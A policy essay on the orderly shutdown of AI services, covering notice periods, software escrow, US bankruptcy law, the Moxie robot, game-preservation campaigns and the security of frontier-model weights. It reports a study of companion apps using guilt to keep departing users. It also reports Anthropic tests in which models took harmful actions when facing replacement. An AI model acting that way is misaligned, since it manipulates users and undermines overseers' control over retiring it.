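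The AMA's requirement to warn patients at the beginning of care could easily apply to AI services. A companion or therapy service could tell people when they sign up how long its money is likely to last and what happens if it closes. It is less clear whether such a warning is enough. *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* reports on interviews in which one developer thought ending support after a trial was a grey area, since participants hear many times that they may not benefit. Another described a paralysed man's shock at losing an exoskeleton he had trained for months to use. A warning reduces the surprise but not the loss, so it should shorten the required notice only slightly.

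### The content of an orderly shutdown

Notice should last as long as people need to replace what they are losing. No study has tested particular notice periods for AI services, so the periods below are judgements based on the 30 days common for doctors and the 120 days Massachusetts sets for hospitals.

| Users | Minimum notice | What they should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an account | 30 days | Export, and a refund for unused time |
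| People whose agents act for them | 30 days | A list of pending tasks and payments in the first week |
| People who rely on the service for work or daily life | 60 days | Time to run a replacement alongside it |
| Users of companions | 60 days | The character's text and memories, and a fixed last day |
| Patients in a therapy program | 90 days | A summary for a clinician, and help in finding one |
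| People with implants | As long as the implant is in use | Spare parts and repair information |

The operator cannot reliably sort its users into these rows. Instead, it can base the notice period on how it marketed the product. A companion app would give everyone 60 days, and a general assistant would let users ask for another 30 days without having to prove anything.

A closing medical practice stops taking new patients, and an AI operator should stop taking new users on the day it announces its closure. Anyone who joins in the last month will soon lose the service. Annual subscriptions should stop renewing on the same day, and monthly ones should not run past the closing date. An operator still looking for a buyer has a reason to keep adding users, because a shrinking service sells for less. It could do so if the sign-up page gives the possible closing date, but it should not sell new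 users annual subscriptions.

For a companion app with 60 days' notice, the steps might be:

1. On the first day, the operator emails every account, puts the closing date in the app, stops sign-ups and renewals, and names the person or firm that will hold the records.
2. Within three days of a request, it delivers the export.
3. On day 30, it writes again to everyone who has not opened the first message or requested a copy.
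4. On day 60, the conversations end, but users can still sign in to read and download their records.
5. On day 90, the custodian deletes whatever no buyer has lawfully acquired and no lawsuit requires, and confirms this to users.

Throughout the closure, the program must keep responding to talk of suicide by offering a helpline in the user's own country that is staffed by people, and the operator should check that the numbers work. As an inexpensive equivalent of Koenig's ambulance, the app's address should show the helplines, the date of closure and the custodian's contact details for at least a year, because some people will come back in distress without having read any of the emails.

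### What the system should tell users in its last weeks

The companion a user has chatted with every evening is the operator's most effective and most dangerous way to give notice. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies tried to hold the user back through guilt, hints at a secret or role-played force. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 31 for Replika and 26.5 for Character.AI. Flourish, a wellness app, never did this in its 200 replies.

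The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. After a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, but enjoyment did not. Anger at the manipulative replies led people to write more but did not account for the extra time. These were short chats with an unfamiliar companion, so they cannot show how somebody would respond to a last goodbye from a companion they had used for three years. On an ordinary evening such a reply keeps the user for another minute or two, but in a service's final week it could keep them talking past the deadline for saving their records.

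The operator should therefore write a fixed notice that appears at the start of every session, visibly separate from the character, and gives the closing date and export instructions. The model should not generate these facts itself, because it could falsely tell users that the service will stay open, just as Character.AI's chatbot falsely promised confidentiality. The character can keep its usual manner, because Replika's users suffered when their companions turned cold. It can talk over shared memories and help users write down what they want to keep, as many Soulmate users did with their companions.

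The companion should not claim to be afraid or dying, beg the user to stay, ask for money, or promise to return unless a successor has signed. The operator can check this before the announcement by sending the companion a few hundred farewells and reading the replies, as the researchers did. Flourish's result suggests that a companion can pass this test with no violations.

### Whether long notice does harm

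Some services should not stay open for 60 days. Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara AI, after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, 2025). A founder who believes this cannot reasonably keep such people talking to the program for two more months. The operator can switch off the risky conversations at once but keep the records, the helplines and, if it can pay for them, counsellors to answer messages. Similarly, a doctor whose licence the Texas board revokes must stop practising immediately but still notify patients.

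People in the experiment by Kim and colleagues felt less loss when they had a warning, so the evidence leans against the concern that long notice prolongs grief. Uncertainty seems more harmful than a long notice period. Users who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck trying to undo it, so an operator that has decided to close should set a date and keep to it.

Founders' greatest fear is a run. Depositors rush to a failing bank because it pays the first in the queue in full and may have nothing left for the last. Users have no such reason to rush to copy their conversations, since one person's copy leaves everyone else's intact, but they do have reason to rush to spend prepaid credits. If customers who would normally spend their balances over six months spend them in a week, the operator faces six months of computing bills at once. A weekly spending limit, with a refund of the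 remainder, would slow the run, provided the operator has kept the money.

Staff may also leave before the closing date. Carney lost its stroke service on 16 August, fifteen days before it closed. An AI service needs far fewer people, and a bonus payable on the last day may keep the two or three engineers it depends on. Character.AI's experience offers some reassurance that a public warning need not drive buyers away. It warned that it might close and kept running, and the cash bid for its platform more than doubled at auction.

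## Escrow and the right to keep a system running

Notice gives users time to move, but some need the same system to keep running. For that to happen after the operator shuts down, someone else must have a complete copy of the system, the legal right to use it and enough money to run it. Businesses have long used software escrow to secure the copy and the legal right, but for AI the money is usually harder to secure.

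### How software escrow works

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and change. Suppliers usually give customers only a compiled version, which runs but is very hard to change. If the supplier fails, the customer's copy works until an update to something it depends on, such as the operating system, breaks it, and then nobody is left who can easily repair it.

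Suppose a regional insurer handles its claims with a program from a firm of twenty people. An escrow would work like this:

1. The insurer, the firm and an escrow agent sign an agreement. The firm deposits the source code and the instructions for building the program, and sends a new copy after every major update.
2. The agent verifies the deposit. It can simply check that the files open, or it can build the program on a clean computer and see whether it runs.
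3. A release event occurs. The agreement lists these events in advance, and they usually include insolvency.
4. The insurer asks for the code. The firm has perhaps ten days to object, and an arbitrator settles any dispute.
5. The insurer repairs and runs the program under a licence that the firm granted when they signed. The licence normally covers only the insurer's own business.

Testing an escrow deposit costs extra, so customers are tempted to skip it. Jordaan writes in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* that almost no deposits are complete or usable when the escrow company Codekeeper first tests them. Codekeeper sells these tests and Jordaan gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because programmers often rely on settings and tools they have never written down.

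Many clauses that penalise a company for filing for bankruptcy are unenforceable under US law, so a supplier might contest an escrow release that depends on insolvency alone. A safer agreement adds release events that do not mention bankruptcy, such as thirty days without support.

### Lubrizol and section 365(n)

The insurer's licence matters as much as its copy of the code, and a bankrupt company can reject unfinished contracts. Lubrizol, an American chemicals company, had a non-exclusive licence to use a metal-coating process owned by Richmond Metal Finishers. Richmond entered Chapter 11 and rejected the licence, hoping to earn more from the process without it. In 1985 a federal appeals court allowed the rejection, so Lubrizol could no longer use the process and could only claim damages, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains.

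The ruling alarmed businesses that relied on licensed technology, because they could now lose the right to use it if the licensor went bankrupt. A Senate report, quoted by the law firm Skadden (2010), warned of "an end to the system of licensing of intellectual property". In 1988, after lobbying mainly by the computer industry, Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

If a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence, the licensee can now either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term, including any extension it was entitled to. Those rights cover the technology and any "embodiment" of it, such as a copy of the source code. A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties, but can still enforce a promise of exclusivity, according to Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009).

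Section 365(n) also protects escrow arrangements in bankruptcy. If the licensee asks in writing, the bankrupt company must hand over the material that the licence or a supplementary agreement, such as an escrow agreement, entitles the licensee to, and must not stop the licensee from getting that material from a third party, such as the escrow agent. Adams Drafting's *Licenses and Bankruptcy* notes that a licence backed by an escrow therefore needs no separate clause about delivering a copy.

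The licensee keeps rights only to the technology as it stood on the filing date, so it has no claim to later versions, as the law firm Fish & Richardson explains. It also cannot make the company do work it promised, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. The company therefore does not have to fix bugs, answer the telephone or run a server.

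A customer can lose money if its contract doesn't price the licence and support separately. Suppose the insurer pays a single fee of $100,000 a year for the program and its support. If it keeps the licence, a court may treat the whole fee as royalties, and the insurer would pay for support it no longer receives. If the contract had set $60,000 for the licence and $40,000 for support, the insurer could spend the $40,000 on its own programmer.

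Congress left trademarks out of section 365(n). The Supreme Court addressed them in Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology (2019), after a bankrupt maker of cooling sportswear rejected a distributor's licence to use its brand. The Court held that rejection breaches the contract but does not cancel it, so the distributor could generally keep using the brand. This reasoning protects rights a company has already granted, but it does not make the company perform. An operator that rejects its contract to run a chatbot can still stop running it.

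A customer's rights may depend on where the supplier becomes insolvent. Canada has protections similar to section 365(n), but England has no equivalent. In Germany, an insolvency administrator can choose not to perform a contract that neither side has completed, and proposals to protect licensees have failed. A customer there who has already paid in full for a permanent licence is safer.

### When the customer never had a copy

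The insurer in the example ran the program on its own computers. Today it would more likely use the program in a browser, while the supplier runs it on rented servers, as most AI operators do. If the supplier failed, the program would stop at once. To restore it, the insurer would need not only the source code but also the database, the server configuration and the keys that let the parts of the system communicate. A release procedure that takes a month would be far too slow.

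Hosting also weakens the insurer's legal position, because the insurer may have no licence to the software, only a right to access it over the internet. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* argues that a licence to secret model weights would probably qualify under section 365(n), but that a contract for access services might not. If it does not, the customer would have only the narrower protection of Mission Product. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that AI contracts often mix licences with hosting and access to data. A business that may need to run the system itself should therefore ask for an express licence to the weights and code when it signs, even if it can use that licence only after a release.

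Escrow companies have responded by covering the whole cloud environment. In the simpler version, the agent holds the passwords to the operator's cloud account. This is cheap, but the account belongs to the bankruptcy estate, so the automatic stay probably prevents the agent from taking it over without the court's permission. The cloud provider may also have already suspended the account over unpaid bills.

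In the stronger version, the agent keeps a duplicate of the environment in its own account, refreshes it every day, and can switch it on within hours. This costs more and gives the agent a second copy of every user's records, so the agent must be bound by the operator's privacy promises. The duplicate also runs only as long as someone pays the bills.

### What an AI escrow would hold

For a companion app or an assistant, a usable deposit would contain:

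- the weights, or the operator's adjustments if it built on a published model
- the serving code, which loads the weights and chooses which of a user's memories to send to the model
- the safety filters, which are often smaller models that check messages and replies for signs of danger
- the character instructions, including the operator's hidden ones
- each user's memory and chats
- the licences for anything that belongs to another model maker, with that maker's consent to a transfer

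The escrow deposit does not need to include the training data. The model can run without it, and including it would add private material to a place that thieves already have reason to attack.

Suppose the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. The file is then 140 gigabytes (GB), which would take a little over three hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection. If the app has 40,000 users with 20 megabytes of text each, their records take up 800 GB. At about two cents per GB a month, the escrow agent could store the weights and the records for less than $20 a month.

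Running the model costs much more. To reply at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory, usually on graphics processors. Two data-centre processors with 80 GB each would hold the 140 GB of weights and leave 20 GB for conversations in progress. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, they would cost $2,880 for thirty days, about a thousand times the price of storing the weights. If 200 users shared the machine, each would pay $14.40.

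Compressing the model to half a byte per weight shrinks it to 35 GB, with some loss of quality, but that is still too big for a typical high-end home graphics card with 24 GB. Smaller models run at home without trouble. badlogic's *Pipi* describes a phone-based robot that talks and remembers things using 8 to 10 GB of memory on a Mac. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *OpenJarvis* reports that models on users' own machines could accurately handle 88.7 per cent of single-turn chat and reasoning queries (one question, one answer). A companion's conversation may run for years, though, and a small local model would give the man who talks to one every evening only a substitute for the companion he had.

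Safety filters are easy to overlook because the app seems to work without them. An AI companion released from escrow without its filters might sound the same as before but respond dangerously to a suicidal user. Some operators rent their filters from another company, and an escrow agent cannot hold a copy of a rented service, so the escrow agreement should name a replacement.

An escrow is most likely to fail because of the operator's licences from other companies. An operator can pass on only what it has the right to pass on, and Baker Donelson notes that many licences for underlying models are non-exclusive and expressly non-transferable. Some licences for published weights also limit how people may use the model or how many monthly users a service may have. Character.AI and Builder.ai both filed in Delaware. According to Morgan Lewis, courts in the federal circuit that includes Delaware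 do not let a bankrupt company keep a non-exclusive licence, even for its own use, if the law would bar a transfer without the licensor's consent. The supplier of the underlying model could then decide whether the service survived. An operator can reduce this risk while it is healthy by getting the supplier's written consent to a successor.

Companies mostly protect model weights as trade secrets, and section 365(n) covers trade secrets only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. If an operator lays off its security staff in its last months, its weights might lose that status, and its customers might then lose their right to keep using the model.

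A test of an AI deposit would go further than a test of an ordinary software deposit. The agent could restore the system on clean machines, send the live and restored versions the same 200 messages, and compare the replies. The wording will normally vary, but the filters should catch the same dangerous messages in both versions. The agent should also load the memories of a few consenting users and check that the character can recall them.

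### Escrow products for AI

According to Jordaan, Codekeeper's AI Escrow service backs up a customer's models, prompts, workflows, settings and data every day, and rebuilds the system from the backup to prove that the backup works. Jordaan's main argument for buying the service is that two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable to every customer on 12 June 2026, the same day the US government gave Anthropic an export control directive.

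That example shows the limits of the service. Anthropic's customers could have deposited the prompts and workflows they had written, but not Anthropic's weights. A rebuilt system would have needed another company's model, and even an escrow agent that held the weights might have been subject to the same order. The service protects what customers have built around a model, which is valuable, but it does not keep the model itself available.

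There is as yet no good public evidence that an AI escrow has kept a service running after its operator failed. Jordaan describes no case in which Codekeeper released an AI deposit after an operator failed, though releases from escrow are usually private, so some may have happened. Baker Donelson reports that escrow of source code or weights is gaining traction, and Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that there had been virtually no bankruptcy cases to show how courts would treat AI assets.

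### Moxie

The closest public example of such a release involved no escrow agent. Embodied, an American company, made Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told parents that the robots would probably stop working within days, that it could not afford refunds, and that its terms of service let it end the service without notice. It also said Moxie could not work without the cloud and that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally.

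Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* then announced a partial solution, free software that families could run on a home computer in place of the company's servers, which would stop by 30 January 2025. Parents first had to install a final update on the robot while those servers were still running. A robot that missed the update could not be switched to the home computer, even if its owner had the new software.

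According to DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's guide, the robot kept its daily missions and its reading and exercise activities but lost the app for parents and some newer activities, such as a story maker. Parents could now choose the schedule, leave out activities their child disliked and write simple conversations. They needed some technical confidence and a paid account with OpenAI, whose models turned the child's speech into text and wrote the replies.

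Embodied's earlier statement was therefore wrong about the robot but partly right about the cloud. The software coordinated the robot from within the home, but the language model still ran on someone else's servers. Embodied offered no support or warranty and directed parents to a Reddit group. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* warns that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to complete the setup. It adds that Aldebaran, which made the NAO and Pepper robots used in schools, later collapsed too, leaving the future of those robots in doubt.

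An independent company, Moxie Robots, says that it bought the rights to the robot, but that the old user data did not transfer and Moxie will not remember the child or past conversations. It also disclaims responsibility for terms that customers had agreed with Embodied. This was good for privacy, and better than parents had been led to expect, because Embodied's FAQ had told them that a buyer would receive the data. But to a child who had talked to Moxie for a year, it was effectively a new robot. If families had been able to export their child's memories, each could have decided whether to transfer them.

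A maker could now avoid most of this by planning for its own closure from the start. Hackaday's *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI* describes a robot that can hold a conversation with everything running on the owner's hardware. A company that sells a talking toy today could include a simpler local mode that the owner can switch on at any time, so nobody would have to install a final update before it was too late.

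### Three routes to continuity

An escrow agent can release a deposit to business customers, to a successor that runs the service for everybody, or to the public.

Escrow works most easily for business customers. A law firm with a model tuned on its own contracts can sign a confidentiality agreement, rent processors and hire an engineer. Releasing the system to only a few such customers keeps the weights secret, so a buyer can still pay for the rest of the business. Such a limited release doesn't help people who used the same operator's free app.

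A successor host helps the most people, because users need no technical skill and share the cost of the machines. Without buying the company, a non-profit could take on this role, or a rival with a licence to serve existing users only. If the old operator lost money on every user, the host will too unless it spends less, which it could do by training no new models, buying no advertising and accepting no new accounts. It would have to be at least as careful with users' records as the old operator had promised to be, and would need somebody on duty when a filter flagged a user as in danger.

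Public release does not depend on any company's survival, but nobody can reverse it. If a flaw in the filters appears a month later, the operator cannot make people install a correction. Publishing the weights also ends their secrecy and most of their sale value, which leaves less for creditors, and the weights of a powerful model could be dangerous if misused. Few users could run a large model themselves. Public release suits small models and devices like Moxie, mainly when no buyer or host has come forward.

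| Route | Who pays to run it | Who is helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Each customer | Firms with a licence and engineers | Consumers get nothing |
| Successor host | The host, through subscriptions or a reserve | Nearly all users | The host may fail too |
| Public release | Each user | Users with technical skill and hardware | Nobody can withdraw or correct it |

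Moxie owners who used OpenMoxie relied on publicly released software, and those who joined the new company relied on a successor host. Neither group got back the memories stored on Embodied's servers. Whether an escrow agreement releases the model weights publicly or transfers them to a successor host, it also has to return each user's records to that user separately, encrypted with a key that the other recipients do not have.

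### Stop Killing Games

Video game players have already asked legislators for a right to keep a system running. Many games stop working when the publisher turns off its servers, even if the player bought the game outright. Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game The Crew in 2024, and the resulting campaign, Stop Killing Games, gathered more than 1.29 million signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026). An initiative with a million valid signatures obliges the European Commission to reply, but not to propose a law.

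The organisers asked that publishers leave games playable when support ends. The rule would cover only future games, and publishers would not have to keep paying for servers or give up ownership. The European Commission refused in June 2026. According to its communication *on the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), a legal duty could override publishers' copyright or force them to disclose trade secrets, would take engineering time, and could expose players to security risks once nobody maintained the game. The Commission concluded that the duty would be disproportionate and planned to start talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct.

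These objections apply unevenly to a failed AI operator. Copyright gives a publisher control over a game it may want to sell again, whereas whoever runs an insolvent estate mainly wants the best price. A duty that applied only after every buyer had declined would cost the creditors little. The engineering work is modest if programmers plan for closure from the beginning, which is why the organisers left existing games out. Other companies' licences are a bigger problem for AI than for games, since a game may still work without a song or a car brand, but a chatbot does nothing without its model. Security is a fair concern in both cases, and the OpenMoxie guide asks parents to have a reasonably secure home network.

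European consumer groups told the Commission that some single-player games contact the publisher's server only to check that the player has a valid copy. Such a game could easily keep working without the server, and so could an AI app that runs a small model on the user's phone but checks a subscription online. The operator would only have to remove the check, and it would have no good reason to refuse.

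The Commission's account of existing EU law is also useful to users of AI services, because the directive on digital content and services is not limited to games. If a company ends a service sooner than consumers could reasonably expect, they may be entitled to a proportionate refund. Someone who pays in advance for five years and loses the service after four should get the fifth year's money back. Companies should also repay unspent in-game currency, and the same reasoning would cover an AI user's unspent credits. A term that lets the company stop at any time without a clear reason or reasonable notice may be unfair, and unfair terms do not bind consumers. These rights work well against a large publisher that has closed one game, but a user owed a refund by an insolvent operator has to claim it from the estate alongside other creditors.

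Legislators elsewhere have given the campaign no more than that. The UK government told petitioners in 2025 that it had no plans to change the law. In California, the Protect Our Games Act would have required publishers to give sixty days' notice and then provide a version that worked without their servers, a patch or a full refund. The state Assembly passed it by 43 votes to 16, but Holt (2026), in *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*, reported on 30 June that it had failed in a Senate committee. Four senators voted for it, three against and the rest abstained, according to the Chinese games site 3DM. The bill needed the votes of a majority of the members, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no. The campaign said it was seriously considering a federal bill.

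In Europe the campaign turned to amending the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law (Techdirt, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*, 2026). The Commission presented its proposal on 11 November 2026 (Steininger, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Two trade bodies immediately attacked the proposal's restrictions on loot boxes, virtual currency, pay-to-win features and techniques for keeping players online (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). The European Parliament and national governments can still amend it. As of early December 2026, the campaign had not won a binding duty to keep games playable in the EU, the UK or California, despite exceptional public support. Users of AI services have no comparable movement and are unlikely to gain a general right to continuity soon.

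### Who could hold the right for consumers

Ordinary users are rarely beneficiaries of an escrow, because businesses get escrow by negotiating for it and consumers usually just click "agree". Consumers also usually have permission to use a service but no licence to the software behind it, so they have no licence to keep under section 365(n). Very few of them could do anything with a 140 GB file. Cost is not the main reason. If an agent charged $5,000 a year, an app with 40,000 users would pay 12.5 cents a year for each of them.

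One organisation could hold the right for all users. An operator could appoint a users' trustee, such as a charity or a professional trust company, which is separate from any trustee the bankruptcy court appoints. When the service launches, the operator would grant the users' trustee a licence to run the system for existing users, directly or through a host, if the service stops. The licence should take effect at launch, with only its use postponed, because section 365(n) preserves rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing. A licence granted in the month before the filing could be challenged as a gift at the creditors' expense.

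The users' trustee would see the results of each test of the deposit and could complain if the operator let the deposit go out of date. After a release, the trustee would choose the host and ask each user whether to pass on their records. Its right could end once a buyer had kept the service running for a year, so that buyers would not fear a competing copy. Selling one licence does not make the rest worthless. Disney's non-exclusive licence, for example, did not stop another bidder from offering more for Character.AI's platform.

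No court appears to have ruled on such an arrangement. A judge might doubt that a body that had never used the technology was a genuine licensee, although the text of section 365(n), reproduced in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), does not require earlier use. The operator would also choose and pay the trustee that oversees it. Letting a regulator dismiss the trustee would reduce that conflict of interest.

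A regulator could hold the right instead. It does not go out of business, and it can require every operator of a certain kind to make a deposit, including those that would not volunteer. But its priorities may differ from those of users, as those of the attorneys general did in the Character.AI case, and it might reasonably prefer that a companion app close. Many users would also object to a government agency holding their conversations. A regulator is therefore better suited to ordering a release than to running one, and the users' trustee should not give it the records.

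## Frontier models and AI agents

A charity acting as users' trustee could safely hold the weights of a small companion model but not those of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, because criminals and foreign governments would try to steal them. A sudden shutdown is also more disruptive when it affects the strongest systems. An agent may stop partway through a purchase, after the user's money has been sent, and thousands of firms may lose the same supplier on the same day.

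### Weights as a hazardous asset

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

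Many of Fable's safeguards are outside the weights. Safety filters called classifiers block requests and replies that look like help with an attack, and Anthropic also checks past use for signs of misuse. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a model's weights can usually train such refusals away. A buyer who acquired Fable's weights without the classifiers and monitoring would therefore own something close to Mythos.

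A frontier model's weights are also small enough to carry off on a portable drive. If a model has two trillion weights of one byte each, the file is two terabytes. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of security for weights, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable governments. An escrow agent that normally guards accounting software has little reason to pay for the upper levels. A deposit there would give thieves a second, easier target, so a lab that wants a copy held elsewhere needs a custodian at least as secure as itself. The lab's own security may also decline as it runs out of money, since the engineers who watch for intruders can easily find other jobs.

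A section 363 sale normally goes to whoever offers the creditors the most. Judges look for the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so they can accept a lower bid if the seller justifies it. Suppose a lab owes $3 billion to creditors who all rank equally, and it has only its model weights to sell. One bidder offers $900 million but has no security team, while another has a good team but offers $600 million. Choosing the safer bidder would cut the creditors' recovery from 30 cents on the dollar to 20, and a trustee who works for those creditors should not have to make that choice.

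By law, when a pharmacy goes bankrupt, only buyers registered to handle controlled drugs may take its opioids. Bidders for a frontier model's weights could face a similar test before anyone considers their price. They would have to name their owners, pass a security inspection and show that they can run the safeguards. The company that won Character.AI's platform had existed for one day when it became the opening bidder, and the seller wanted to keep the name of the company's backer secret. A bidder like that should not qualify to buy the weights of a model with Mythos's abilities.

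If nobody qualifies, the estate still has to pay for guarding the weights. A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, but the US Supreme Court limited that power in Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (1986). The trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company had abandoned a site with leaking tanks of toxic oil, which ended the guard service there. The Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. The ruling would stop a trustee from abandoning weights only where such a law exists.

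The estate could still delete the weights or transfer them to a secure custodian. Deletion is safer, but a custodian could keep the weights until published models caught up, and then sell or release them. Anthropic's tests suggest that some abilities spread quickly to other models. A report on software flaws that Fable had found alarmed the US government, but several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Those tests covered only that report, not everything Mythos can do, so the custodian would need to run its own.

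### Foreign buyers and staff

Export controls require a licence to send certain technology abroad. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* explains that they can also restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States. A bankrupt lab could therefore break the rules without sending anything overseas, for instance by showing technical files to a bidder's foreign engineer or depositing them with an escrow agent that employs foreign administrators.

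In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May the next administration announced that it would drop the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead restricted two particular models by letter. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bidders can read a published rule before they make an offer, but they cannot predict a restriction imposed by letter.

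Foreign buyers also face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews purchases for risks to national security. The review can take 45 days, an investigation another 45 and the president's decision 15 more, for a total of 105 days. Character.AI expected its whole case to take only about 80 days before the sale closed. The possible delay alone would lead a bankrupt lab losing money every day to prefer a domestic buyer.

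The committee can require the parties to divide a business. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the American arm of a Chinese company, Wanxiang, bought most of it, while its work for the US government went to an American firm. Similarly, a foreign buyer could acquire a lab's consumer app but not its most dangerous model weights. The app alone may still raise concerns, since the committee's objections led the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell it in 2020. The committee cannot review a sale to a purely American buyer, even a careless one.

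### Safety promises after a failure

On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks frontier developers to adopt four practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*:

- internal controls that track dangerous abilities and block cyberattacks
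- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an external auditor to check them
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

The White House also said that representatives of the six companies would meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, Deutscher reports.

*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each practice also relies on something a failing company tends to lose. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over from the board, and safety staff usually lose their jobs. Under Chapter 11, the company can keep the safety team but may reject the auditor's contract. A buyer that never signed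 the accord has no obligations under it.

Binding law does more, but it has gaps. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, which must include how they protect unpublished weights. A lab that keeps operating in Chapter 11 still has to obey the law. But the law applies to companies that have trained a frontier model, and its strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that bought the weights and trained nothing might fall outside it.

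In June, Anthropic also promised the US government early access for its testers to the company's most advanced models, and prompt warnings about serious ways round its safeguards. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A buyer might not inherit these promises, but it would have a strong reason to keep them, because the department could impose the controls again. If it did, users would lose the service.

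The surest way to bind a buyer to safeguards is to write them into the court's sale order, including how long the buyer must keep monitoring and who may inspect it. A judge would need a public standard to copy, because creditors and bidders cannot argue about conditions they are not allowed to read. The government has its own framework for reviewing frontier models, but it was still confidential on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

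### Shutting down an agent

When a chatbot closes, the conversation stops, but an agent's work can continue to have effects. Orders arrive, direct debits leave the bank, and replies come to emails that the user has never seen. The operator should therefore close an agent in this order:

1. **Stop new tasks.** The agent accepts no new instructions and pauses scheduled jobs that would not finish in time.
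2. **Finish or hand back open tasks.** The agent completes what it can safely finish before the closing date. The user gets everything else back with its documents and deadlines.
3. **Revoke access.** The user's bank, email provider and other services withdraw the agent's permissions, and the user changes any password it held.
4. **Deliver a log.** The user gets a list of what the agent did, with confirmation numbers, and of anything that will still happen by itself.

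The operator should send a draft of the log in the first week, because users need it to check the other steps. The final version comes last so that it can include the withdrawal of access.

Suppose an operator announces on 1 March that its agents will stop running on 31 March. One user's agent is buying a washing machine for $640 and preparing her US federal tax return, which is due on 15 April.

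If the agent has not paid for the machine, it can give her the link and its reasons for choosing that model. If it has ordered one for delivery on 12 April, she needs the order number, the delivery time and the last date for returns. The shop might not charge her card until it dispatches the machine. If so, cancelling the agent's card number on 31 March will make the payment fail, and she may lose the order. She should give the shop another card first, or leave the old number open for that shop alone with a limit of $640. If the connection drops during payment, the agent should first ask the shop whether the order exists, since trying again could buy two machines.

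The agent has collected her wage and interest statements and drafted her tax return. It should not hurry to file before the closure, because she is legally responsible for the contents and needs time to check and sign the return. The tax authority usually accepts or rejects an electronic return within a day or two, and reports a rejection to the software that sent the return. If the agent files on 31 March and she has mistyped a number, the rejection may go to a server that no longer exists, and she will believe she has filed. The agent should therefore file nothing after about 24 March, and should then give her the draft and the statements in a form that an accountant or another program can open. If she needs longer, she can ask for an extension to 15 October, but she must still pay by 15 April what she expects to owe. If she has already filed and approved a bank payment for that day, the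 payment will go ahead without the agent, so the log must list it.

Revoking an agent's access should not depend on its cooperation. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that, in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. These scenarios were invented and do not show that a shopping agent would resist closure, but the bank has no reason to rely on the agent when it can cut off access itself. The operator should also keep staff watching the agents until they have no permissions left.

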